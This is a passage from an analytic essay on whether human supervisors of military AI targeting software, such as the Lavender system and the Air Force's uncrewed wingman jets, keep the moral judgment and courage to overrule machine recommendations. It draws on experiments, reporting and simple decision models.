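How far these findings apply to war also depends on the task. Finding a growth on a screen is narrow work with a definite answer. Sánchez reviews AI in medicine and finds clear benefits in such tasks, but not in open-ended diagnosis, where a doctor has to combine many kinds of information and choose a plan. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and doctors without it scored 74 percent, although the model alone scored 92 percent. The trial used written cases and a model that is now old, but it shows that people can have a better adviser and gain little from it. Deciding whether destroying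 a truck is worth the lives of two bystanders is closer to open-ended diagnosis than to spotting a growth.

Colonoscopy also has a score that everyone accepts, because a pathologist examines the tissue and says whether it was an adenoma. The nearest equivalent for the lieutenant is how often she vetoes a strike, but this is a poor measure. If she vetoes eight requests in 100 in her first month and four in 100 a year later, she may have become careless, or the software may have improved, or the enemy may have stopped using civilian trucks. Budzyń's team faced the same difficulty when their patients changed, but they at least knew each patient's age and sex. Targets change much faster, and nobody records how morally difficult each one is.

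A better score would use only strikes that investigators had examined afterwards, but there would be few of these. Careful investigators who agree on every fact can also disagree about whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive.

### Whether anyone has measured moral skill

No published study appears to have measured moral skill before and after automation in any profession, including the armed forces. The pilots and doctors took tests of technical skill. Warner's survey in Iraq covered the conduct of soldiers who were not supervising machines, and *What is Human in Judgment?* is about reliance on AI advice. Vallor's prediction and the opposite claim, that supervisors acquire new moral skills, are therefore untested.

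The best-known psychological test of moral reasoning is the Defining Issues Test, which James Rest developed in the 1970s. It presents dilemmas and scores people on which considerations they rank as most important. But a written dilemma already singles out the facts that matter, while much of the lieutenant's moral skill lies in picking those facts out of a video. Someone could also reason well on a test in a quiet room and still approve everything at the end of a long shift.

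A better test would show the supervisor realistic invented cases on her own console, without the software's recommendation. Some would contain a reason to hold fire that she could find if she looked. Examiners would record whether she noticed it, what she did next and what reasons she gave. She would take the test before her unit adopted the software and again every year, with different cases of similar difficulty. Units that had not yet adopted the software would take the same tests, which would help separate its effect from that of other changes.

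An armed force could easily find enough supervisors for the study. If supervisors at first hold fire in 80 percent of the cases where they should, and the researchers want a good chance of detecting a fall to 70 percent, the standard formula calls for about 290 answers in each round. Fifteen supervisors could provide these by judging 20 cases each. In practice the study would need more people, since one supervisor's answers tend to resemble one another.

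Deciding which answers are right would be harder. The examiners could ask a panel of experienced officers, military lawyers and civilians to judge each case separately, and keep only the cases on which nearly everyone agreed. This would give a fair score for plain errors, such as missing a child beside the truck, but it would exclude the cases on which decent people differ, where practical wisdom may matter most. In those cases, the panel could grade a supervisor's reasons instead of her verdict, though graders tend to prefer reasons like their own.

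The panel and the first round of testing also need people who learned to judge targets without the software. Natali and colleagues call for long-term studies in medicine and for monitoring of AI's effects as they occur. Hospitals can still do this, because many doctors work without AI at least some of the time. An armed force that adopts targeting software in all its units at once will have nobody left to compare with, and it cannot later measure how well its officers judged targets before the change.

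## Whether operators will overrule the machine

An alert supervisor can notice that something is wrong with a recommendation and approve it anyway. The lieutenant might think the crates on the truck look like vegetable boxes and still press "approve", because the software is usually right and her commander is waiting. A human veto protects civilians only if supervisors act on doubts like hers.

### Why a doubtful supervisor approves

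Speed is part of the reason. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March 2026 post in which Admiral Cooper said AI tools can turn processes that used to take hours or days into seconds. Once the other steps take seconds, the lieutenant is the slowest part, and everyone can see that the strike is waiting for her.

A supervisor who doubts the software may also have no way to test her doubt. To make a good case for rejecting the strike, she needs evidence from another source, such as a second camera or a report from the ground. Otherwise she has only a vague feeling to set against a confidence score. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports experiments run in Australia in 2024. People decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled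 what was on the screen. In fairly simple scenes, where people felt confident in what they saw, the labels made no significant difference. That is reassuring about people who can see for themselves, but a supervisor often has little to go on except the label.

Automation bias further weakens an operator's slight doubts. In the War on the Rocks essay on the "triage trap", the typical case is a commander who sees several plausible targets on the screen but picks the wrong one because the software recommended it, giving the others too little weight.

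Rank matters because a recommendation carries the authority of the people who adopted the software and set its thresholds. A lieutenant who rejects a recommendation may be telling a colonel that he approved a bad target list.

The operator also risks more blame for rejecting the strike than for approving it. If she rejects it and the truck turns out to carry rockets that kill soldiers on her own side, her name is in the log. If she approves it and the truck was carrying vegetables, often nobody finds out, and if somebody does, she shares the blame with the analyst, the engineer and the commander.

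The weapon's design can also affect whether an operator overrules it. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equal. This bias favours restraint when the lieutenant is in the loop and must approve each strike, but it favours letting the machine proceed when she is on the loop and it will strike unless she intervenes.

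### How much doubt is enough

A simple model shows how unequal blame affects her decision. Suppose she can only approve or reject a strike. Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *c* the cost of rejecting a right one, and *w* the cost of approving a wrong one. If she approves, she pays *w* whenever the recommendation is wrong, so the average cost is *pw*. If she rejects, she pays *c* whenever it is right, so the average cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. Rejecting is better when *pw* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which simplifies to:

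*p* > *c* / (*c* + *w*)

Suppose, for illustration, that killing the people in a civilian truck is nine times as bad as letting a military truck escape, so *c* is 1 and *w* is 9. The threshold is then 1/10, so the operator should reject the strike if she thinks the recommendation has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong.

Now suppose her superiors reprimand officers who miss targets and rarely investigate wrong approvals. For her career, *c* might be 3 and *w* might be 1, which makes the threshold 3/4. An officer who thought only of her career would approve the strike unless she was more than 75 percent sure it was a mistake.

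When the operator's doubt about a strike is between 10 and 75 percent, rejecting it is right, but she expects to suffer for it. Moral courage in this job means rejecting it anyway. Below 10 percent, rejecting the strike would be a mistake, even if it felt brave. Above 75 percent, even an operator who cared only about her career would reject it.

The sacrifice that courage requires of the operator also varies within the range. The table compares the average harm she prevents by rejecting the strike with the average damage to her career.

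| Chance that the recommendation is wrong | Net harm prevented by rejecting | Net cost to her career |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 6.0 | 0.2 |

One column measures harm to other people and the other measures harm to the officer, so the units differ and only the trends are meaningful. Rejecting a strike harms her most when her doubt is slight, which is also when it prevents the least harm to others. An officer who approves a strike at 70 percent doubt has much less excuse than one who approves at 15 percent, because she could have prevented a great deal of harm at little risk to herself.

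The operator can often ask for another look instead of approving or rejecting at once. If a second look would settle the matter, she should ask for one whenever the delay would do less harm than the better of those two choices does on average. At a 10 percent chance of error, if she weighs the moral harms, approving and rejecting both do an average harm of 0.9. She should therefore accept a delay that does up to 0.9, nearly as much harm as missing a real target. If she weighs the harms to her career, approving does an average harm of only 0.1, so almost any delay is worse than approving. An armed force that punishes missed targets therefore discourages checking as well as refusing.

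The threshold also depends on the case. If software recommends intercepting a missile heading for a town, and a mistaken launch would only waste an interceptor, *c* is far larger than *w* and the lieutenant should let the launch go ahead even if she has serious doubts. If the object might be an airliner, *w* is enormous. The model doesn't supply *c*, *w* or the probability that the machine is wrong, and practical wisdom consists largely in judging these well.

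### Experiments on following advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment on how people respond to a machine's advice, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been through extensive testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

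Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that, after AI advice, people with the least knowledge of AI and experience with it changed their answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. People who had done well in the practice rounds also changed their answers less often.

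If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI might make supervisors more deferential than no introduction. But the study compared different people and did not train anyone. It also counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measured how much people relied on advice, not whether they relied on it too much.

*What is Human in Judgment?*, which Horowitz also co-wrote, analyzes right and wrong advice separately. It gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, cadets adopted its answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser, human or AI, was well tested, which is a sign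 of calibrated trust. The public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so some of the difference may come from the date rather than military training.

The researchers also reported that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, about the same as the public (45.1 percent), but this figure is probably much too high. If it were right, cadets would resist good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. According to the paper, the figure covers the 516 trials in which the AI contradicted a cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and about 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519 trials. The 516 therefore seem to include nearly every trial with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right and kept her answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice.

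*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested people closer to the lieutenant. Its researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of "algorithmic aversion", a reluctance to accept the machine's recommendations, especially when a strike would put many civilians at risk. Explaining the recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

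Part of this aversion may be good judgment. When more civilians are at risk, *w* is higher, so a supervisor should need less doubt to reject a strike. The result is also evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes.

These experiments are better evidence of whether people believe a machine than of whether they will defy it. The West Point cadets did not risk a promotion by rejecting correct advice, and they earned their small course credit for finishing the survey, whether or not their answers were right. Participants in the aircraft task also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, but the lieutenant sees the recommendation first, which probably makes it harder for her to form her own view.

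### Lavender and the 20-second reviews

The best-known evidence from war suggests the opposite. Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), published in +972 Magazine, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the army during the war in Gaza and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They said that the Lavender system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found that 90 percent of the people were linked to Hamas. According to the sources, the army then told officers to treat a marking almost as an order.

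The 20-second figure comes mainly from one of them, a senior officer whom the article calls B. For junior militants, B. checked only that the target was a man. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a female target was probably a mistake. This check could not catch a common error, in which a militant had given his phone to a son or brother. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

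Lack of time does not fully explain the short reviews. B. reported doing dozens a day, and 60 reviews of 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes. Even if B. had other duties, he could probably have checked some targets for longer. The army had decided that such targets did not deserve a longer check, and another source defended this, saying an officer's time was worth spending only on senior commanders.

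Under the threshold model, if one recommendation in ten is wrong, approving them all without further checks is better than rejecting them all only if killing a man who is not a militant is less than nine times as bad as letting a junior militant live. One source called the junior militants "garbage targets" because they mattered so little to the fighting. On that view, letting one live did little harm, so it is hard to defend approving the recommendations unchecked. The strikes also hit family homes, usually at night, and two sources said that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

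The account also describes unequal blame. B. said that superiors demanded more targets and "really shouted at us", and that on days with too few targets the army attacked people with lower scores. Lowering the threshold would probably have raised the error rate above 10 percent, just when superiors least wanted operators to reject targets.

B. also gave a better reason for trusting the machine. B. said everyone in the unit had lost someone in the Hamas attack of 7 October, and B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Arkin's argument that machines don't feel anger has some force here, but it supports having software check the soldiers' judgment as much as it supports no longer having soldiers check the software.

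The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejects this account. It told the *Guardian* that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, that the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It gave +972 a similar denial.

The army's and the officers' accounts conflict less than they seem to. Army rules may have required an independent examination that some units reduced to a single check. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) points out that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. But the army does deny that the database was a list of approved targets, which contradicts the officers, and outsiders cannot check who is right.

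Later reporting is more favourable to the army. The NZ Herald describes a process in which an analyst vets recommendations before a senior officer adds them to the target bank. *What is Human in Judgment?* says in a footnote, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. The second claim fits +972's account well, since B. also described commanders who had accepted a known error rate.

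If commanders set the error rate, the term "automation bias" doesn't describe what happened well. A reviewer who rejected a target would have been resisting a policy, as would one who objected to the number of civilian deaths, which Lavender did not decide. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) essay adds that such systems let armies find and attack lawful targets faster and on a larger scale, and correcting the machine's mistakes one by one would not change that.

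This may also explain why Israeli personnel in the experiments were so sceptical of an algorithm, while Israeli officers reportedly approved algorithm-generated targets in seconds during the first weeks of the war. Participants in the experiments faced no penalty for refusing a target, and no superior was demanding more targets. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two groups and their settings also differed in other ways.

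### Petrov and the crews who refused

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, is famous for refusing to believe a machine. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

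Petrov later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new and which he thought the armed forces had rushed into service. By his own account, he was still far from certain. Dismissing a real attack would have deprived Soviet leaders of critical minutes to respond, while confirming a false one might have led them to start a nuclear war.

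Petrov could not launch anything himself, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war. But his case shows that a supervisor can reject a machine's warning under great pressure when he has reasons of his own. It also shows how little an institution may value this. He received no reward at the time, and he said his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly during the alarm.

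The Reaper crews in the earlier examples also had their own reasons. The crew who refused to fire in 2015 knew how the enemy usually dressed and moved in such villages, and the acting sergeant thought she could see a child on the motorbike. They could also wait, since the pilot's refusal caused a delay of about ten minutes. B. had only a name, a score and a voice to go on, and probably had less reason to doubt any particular target.

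Petrov's refusal and those of the crews are famous partly because they turned out to be right. These cases show that operators can refuse, but not that they often do or that refusing is usually wise.

### Overruling a machine that is right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* presents this as a wrongful override, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The Navy's inquiry suggests that the crew misread the evidence more than they rejected a clear identification. The system recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and took it for a fighter.

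Either way, the ship's data was better than the crew's judgment. The disaster also differs from the lieutenant's case because the crew's mistake led them to fire, and the deaths cannot be undone. A supervisor who wrongly vetoes a strike lets a real target go, which can also be deadly if the target is a rocket launcher, but in most cases she or someone else will have another chance to attack it.

Armed forces could therefore let any supervisor stop an attack that the software recommends, but require a second person or a new source of evidence before anyone attacks something the software has classified as civilian. This rule would suit attacks on trucks and houses better than defense against incoming missiles, when holding fire may be fatal.

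Wrongful vetoes also add up when the machine is very accurate. Suppose the lieutenant reviews 1,000 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and vetoes eight of the wrong ones along with 5 percent of the right ones. She prevents eight wrong strikes and loses about 50 legitimate targets. If a wrong strike counts 9 times as much as a lost target, as above, her vetoes do more good than harm, by 72 to about 50. If she vetoed 10 percent of the right ones, she would lose 99 targets and do more harm than good, so a brave supervisor with poor judgment can be worse than a timid one who approves everything.

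### Protecting those who refuse

The law gives some protection to a supervisor who overrules the machine. Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, and the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. But the protocol sets no threshold for doubt, and the United States has not ratified it. An officer who refuses to shoot prisoners has a strong defence, but one who rejects a strike because she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the truck is civilian has made a judgment that her superiors can hold against her without ordering her to do anything unlawful.

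Most of the operator's protection therefore has to come from the institution. According to the *War on the Rocks* essay, doctrine, the climate that commanders create and the criteria for evaluating officers determine whether judgment counts as a duty or as "friction". A speech about moral courage will not change much if the commander counts approved targets and ignores wrong approvals.

Removing the penalty for refusing would leave a supervisor with no reason to approve anything doubtful, and other soldiers would suffer the consequences. Equal penalties for both mistakes would not be right either. If *c* and *w* were both 1, the threshold would be 50 percent, still far above 10 percent. To align her interests with the moral stakes, her superiors would have to treat a wrong approval as nine times as serious as a missed target.

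Heavier punishment is a poor way to achieve this, because it encourages people to hide mistakes. Superiors could instead investigate approvals as thoroughly as refusals and judge each decision by what the supervisor knew at the time, which would avoid the hindsight that Hawley criticised after the Patriot shootdowns. They could also let the supervisor request another look without giving a reason, up to a set number of times per shift.

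Since 1976 pilots in American civil aviation have been able to report their own mistakes to a NASA programme, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. Armed forces could run a similar programme for supervisors to report that they had approved a strike despite their doubts. The forces would learn which doubts supervisors were suppressing, though they could not offer immunity for war crimes.

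Invented cases might help keep supervisors alert, and could also test whether they will overrule the machine. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting mistakes in an AI system's output to see whether its users catch them. In its military example, operators should find the mistakes by comparing the AI's conclusions with other data. Investigators debrief them afterwards and tell them about mental health support. If many operators miss the same kind of mistake, the armed force might introduce a checklist.

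Drills that plant mistaken recommendations should also include correct ones that look odd, since otherwise a supervisor could pass by rejecting everything unusual. The planted cases would have to appear during ordinary shifts, with the usual queue and commander waiting. Catching a mistake on a quiet training day shows that a supervisor can recognise it, but not that she would reject it when her commander is demanding more targets.

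## Pilots who direct uncrewed aircraft

The lieutenant at her screen approves or vetoes decisions that she may never have made herself. But a fighter pilot who directs armed uncrewed aircraft learned to fly and fight before she had machines to supervise. She still fires her own weapons, and the enemy can shoot back at her. If supervising weapons can add new moral skills to old ones, it is most likely to do so in her job.

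### The uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters such as the F-35, carry extra sensors and missiles, and take on risks that pilots would otherwise face. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two models into production, General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). The Air Force expected to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run. By late November it wanted at least 500 of these first models by 2032, according to Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026).

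Both models began flight tests in 2025. In July 2026 a Fury fired an inert air-to-air missile at a virtual target (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). A Vengeance fired its first missile in November, and both models are due to fly alongside existing aircraft in a December exercise (Airforce Technology, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). Teamwork with crewed fighters is less advanced. The Vengeance was flying with them by September, but the main teaming trials had not yet begun (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*).

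Two similar aircraft, Turkey's Kizilelma and Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, fired missiles before the Vengeance did. Britain has announced a wingman programme called Storm Fighter. TWZ, the defence news site Rogoway edits, describes a fighter drone called Brontanax as Britain's big step into the field.

The Air Force has not yet chosen the software that will fly the American aircraft. It can license software from any of six companies over six years. Three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) were the first to compete, and the Air Force plans to name a main supplier by summer 2027. The government owns the underlying architecture, so it can move software from one aircraft to another. It will pay a supplier's full licence fee only if the product meets the needs of the people who fight with it and reflects their feedback.

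### Who decides what during a sortie

Under Air Force rules, a Collaborative Combat Aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons", and only a human operator may decide to release them, according to DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), a release on the US military's media service. In the July test, the software found the target, locked on and calculated an intercept course. A supervisor on the ground then gave the order to fire, and the software released the missile, according to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026).

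Suppose a pilot in an F-35 leads two Vengeances on patrol. The accounts of the tests establish only part of what she would do, so the rest of this example is a reconstruction. Before take-off, her commander sets the rules of engagement. She and the planners choose where each CCA may fly, what it should search for, how much danger it may face, and what it should do if it loses contact with her.

In the air, the pilot sends one collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) ahead. The software steers it, keeps it clear of other aircraft and points its sensors. When it reports a contact, she has to decide whether the contact is hostile. She can check her own radar, ask a controller, or send the CCA closer for another look. If she orders a shot, the software carries out the launch. Afterwards she decides whether to shoot again and whether to risk the CCA further or send it home.

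It is less clear how much one order can cover. General Dale White, who manages major weapon programmes for the Pentagon, said the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The pilot's order might cover one aircraft she has identified, or any enemy fighter that enters a certain area in the next ten minutes. In the second case, she would be like a commander who sets limits and launches. The Air Force's rule fits the narrow reading better, but it is only a policy for this programme. Alexander reads Directive 3000.09 as keeping humans in or on the loop for now while leaving room for more autonomous weapons later.

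As in Ukraine, jamming will create pressure for broader orders, because a CCA that has lost contact with its pilot cannot get permission to shoot.

The pilot's decisions also raise fewer moral questions than the lieutenant's. Each model's first shot was an air-to-air missile, and few civilians fly over a battlefield. Her worst likely mistake would be shooting down an airliner or a friendly aircraft, as the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries did. She gets practice in avoiding that, but she rarely has to judge whether a target is worth the lives of bystanders. The CCAs could make her more careful, because she can send one close enough to identify a doubtful contact, where a pilot alone might fire from a distance to protect herself.

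A supervisor does not need to be in a cockpit to make most of these decisions. The supervisor who ordered the July shot was on the ground, and an armed force could give the whole job to a mission manager, who directs several aircraft without flying any.

### How many aircraft one person can direct

The Air Force's accounts of the missile tests cover the aircraft's handling, its data link and how precisely it followed commands, rather than the workload of the person in charge. In Hart's experiment at MIT, one person could run four vehicles with attention to spare, but that person had very few targets and was not also flying an aircraft.

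A simple model shows why the number depends so much on the mission. Let *f* be the share of her attention that the pilot needs for her own aircraft, and suppose each CCA needs *t* seconds of attention every *T* seconds. The most she can direct is:

(1 − *f*) × *T* / *t*

If flying her own aircraft takes 60 percent of a pilot's attention and each CCA needs 15 seconds every two minutes, she can direct at most three. But three leave her only 1.5 spare seconds a minute, while two leave her nine. She needs that spare time to compare sources and think when a contact is doubtful. If all three CCAs report a contact at once, the last one also waits 30 seconds before she looks at it.

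These figures are invented, but they suggest that an air force should not assign each pilot as many CCAs as the pilot can keep flying, because a pilot who can just manage three has no time to question what any of them is doing.

### The pilot as handler

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that the pilot should think of herself as the machine's handler, as a soldier handles a combat dog. Military writers often compare a human and machine working together to a centaur. Wood finds the image useful but incomplete, because it suggests that the two are fused. An autonomous system does things that nobody is controlling at that moment, and people do not trust a partner in the way they trust an extension of themselves. A dog is a closer match because, even when it is well trained and reliable, its handler cannot see why it does what it does, and it may still act against her wishes.

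Wood borrows an account of trust from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use the word for four qualities: being reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. A weapon that consistently finds and destroys vehicles but takes no account of nearby civilians is reliable and capable but not ethical. An air force that asked its pilots for a single trust score would miss this difference.

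Wood thinks trust in an opaque system comes mostly from familiarity. A tank commander, for example, may sense that something is wrong with her vehicle before she can explain why. He therefore wants handlers to work with a system from its training onwards. They should learn what data it was trained on, watch it make mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether its use was lawful and halt a strike if not. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

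Trying to break the system is the most useful part of this proposal. Supervisors see few mistakes from a very accurate machine in service, but a handler who spends weeks trying to fool it could see hundreds.

Wood lists several ways in which machines differ from dogs:

- Many aircraft can share the same software, so one fault can spread to all of them.
- Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while machines fail because of programming errors, jamming, or bad or poisoned data.
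- A dog's mistake usually belongs to a particular situation, but a machine's may reveal a wider flaw.
- Handlers have a closer and more moral bond with dogs than they can expect to have with machines.
- Some of that bond would be harmful, because armed forces buy machines partly so that they can lose them instead of people. One soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a bomb-disposal robot.
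- A dog can be sincere, and it is unclear how a machine could be.

Wood's remedy for attachment is to pair a person with a program, which technicians can load into whichever aircraft is available. The Air Force's architecture might allow this, but its competition between suppliers makes it harder, because a pilot who gets to know one company's software in 2026 may have to start again with another's in 2027. Because suppliers' payment depends on crews' feedback, crews do have some of the influence that Wood wants handlers to have, though they may say more about combat performance than about restraint.

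The shared software is a bigger problem for the analogy than Wood allows. A handler with two dogs can expect them to make different mistakes, so one may stay calm when the other does not, but a pilot with two identical CCAs may take their agreement as confirmation when both have made the same error. The pilot also has less to observe, since a handler can watch a dog's ears and posture while she mostly sees symbols on a display. Wood concedes in a note that owners familiar with their pets are not always better than other people at predicting what the pets will do, and that prediction also takes some technical knowledge. A pilot's feeling that she knows her aircraft is therefore weak evidence that she does.

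Wood's proposal, which he calls a sketch, explains well how a pilot might acquire calibrated trust, but she also needs moral judgment. A dog handler may know exactly when her dog is likely to bite the wrong person, and still has to decide whether it should bite anyone. Wood expects handlers to make such decisions, but getting to know the machine does not teach them how. An experienced pilot may already have that judgment, but a mission manager fresh from training may not.

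He also thinks the analogy makes clear who is responsible, since a handler answers for what her dog does. Holding her responsible is fair if she helped train the dog and can refuse to use it. Otherwise she may be in what *Crisis Governance at the Joints* calls the "moral crumple zone", where the operator nearest to the system takes the blame for other people's choices.

### Feeling responsible for the machine

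Alexander thinks operators may feel responsible for what autonomous weapons do because people become morally "enmeshed" with their machines. He draws partly on the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who treated people and their tools as a single "collective". When a chimpanzee uses a stick to get a banana, Latour writes that the chimp plus the stick "reach" it, using the plural verb. Alexander compares this to the Marine's Rifle Creed, in which a Marine says that he and his rifle will become part of each other.

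He also cites research on bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan. Soldiers named their robots, mourned some that were destroyed, and asked for damaged ones to be repaired without replacing their parts. This shows that people can grow attached to machines, but grief for a lost robot is very different from guilt over what a robot has done. Those robots also saved lives, and soldiers worked with them at close range.

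Alexander's best argument comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a regret that bystanders do not, and most people would think less of him if he shrugged it off. Alexander extends the example to the owner of a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian while she is a passenger. A pilot whose uncrewed aircraft shot down an airliner would surely feel at least as much regret, particularly if she gave the order.

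If so, directing machines does not remove the pilot from the moral side of war. Alexander also quotes the ethicist Jai Galliott, who suggests that operators may suffer moral injury because a system limits their ability to ensure that a killing is just. A veteran pilot may be more exposed to this than a newcomer, because she knows what she would have checked with more time.

Alexander quotes Christian Brose's prediction that intelligent machines will free soldiers to spend more time on "distinguishing between right and wrong". But a pilot could just as easily spend the time a CCA saves directing another CCA. Alexander thinks armed forces will need more ethics training as weapons become more autonomous. He wants ordinary exercises to include dilemmas involving AI, and chaplains and specialists in moral injury to help shape policy on these weapons. He notes that the existing data on operators'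 distress come from drone crews, who still control every step of a strike.

### Software that prompts for virtue

Designers could also try to build moral practice into the pilot's tools. In *Meaningful human control of drones*, Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues (2022) explore this through a thought experiment about two soldiers using an unarmed reconnaissance drone on a United Nations peace mission. The drone chooses its own route, one soldier studies its pictures on a tablet, and the other makes the decisions. The designs are sketches, and nobody tested them on soldiers.

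Each design follows a different ethical theory. In the utilitarian version, the drone adds up weighted scores for the safety of its own troops (weight 5), the feelings of local people (weight 3) and its chances of getting home (weight 1). Flying high scores 2, 0 and 2, for a total of 12, and flying low scores 2, −2 and 1, for a total of 5, so the drone flies high. The weights don't affect this choice, because flying high scores at least as well on every count. If flying low scored 4 for the troops' safety, it would win by 15 to 12 with these weights, but lose by 8 to 7 if the weight on the troops' safety were 3 instead of 5. Whoever sets the weights therefore makes a moral decision before the soldiers switch the drone on.

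The duty-based version reminds soldiers of rules that may apply, such as the protection of civilians, and suggests consulting a commander. The relationship-based version might show the name and face of a hospital's manager and point out that the hospital also distributes food and water. That could help a soldier see what an attack would destroy.

The virtue-ethics version lists virtues that the situation may call for and shows an exemplar, such as "Lieutenant Jones in Peace Mission, 2018", whose case the soldier ideally knows from training. It could also draw on data about the soldier's strengths and weaknesses. This design comes closest so far to Vallor's hope that software might improve moral skill, and it provides the role models that habituation requires.

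Much of practical wisdom lies in noticing that a situation calls for mercy, and a soldier who waits for a reminder to display the word "mercy" may not learn to notice this herself. The reminder could also become routine. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes how principles become procedures and then prompts on a screen, leaving operators formally responsible but with no practical chance to interrupt or disagree.

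Steen and colleagues doubt whether soldiers could use all four perspectives during an operation, and suggest trying them in briefings, debriefings and training. Debriefings suit fighter pilots best, because a pilot who may be under missile attack has no time to read about Lieutenant Jones. An hour after landing, she can replay the sortie, explain why she held fire, and hear what a more experienced pilot would have done.

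### The first generation and the next

Pilots who fought before they directed CCAs meet Vallor's condition for supervisors, because they have made similar decisions themselves. Under the Air Force's rule, they still decide on every shot, so they may make more firing decisions per sortie than they did when they flew alone. But they have less attention for each decision, and the software has often chosen which contacts they see.

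Experience may sometimes mislead a pilot into expecting a collaborative combat aircraft to behave like a human wingman, and a newcomer without that expectation might notice the aircraft's quirks sooner. But a newcomer who knows the machine well still has to judge the contact it has found.

Armed forces may soon run short of veteran pilots. To fly all 500 CCAs at once with two per pilot, the Air Force would need 250 pilots in the air who could direct them. If it has too few, it could train mission managers directly, which would probably be quicker than training them as fighter pilots first.

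These managers would inherit a job that veterans had designed. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes how the habits of a system's early users become an organisation's procedures and training. Suppose a veteran always checks whether a contact is following a civilian air route before she calls it hostile. She does this without thinking, so when she helps to write the checklist, she includes only the instruction to confirm that the contact is hostile. A manager who has never flown the mission can follow the checklist perfectly without checking the air route.

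The loss could be too gradual to notice. Suppose a force has 100 supervisors, all former combat pilots, and each year ten of them leave and ten directly trained managers replace them. Veterans catch 80% of the machine's mistakes, newcomers catch 50%, and the force faces 20 mistakes a year.

| Years after the change | Veterans left | Mistakes caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16 |
| 1 | 90 | 15.4 |
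| 5 | 50 | 13 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

Chance alone would move the yearly count by about two in either direction, so a fall of 0.6 a year would not stand out in any annual review.

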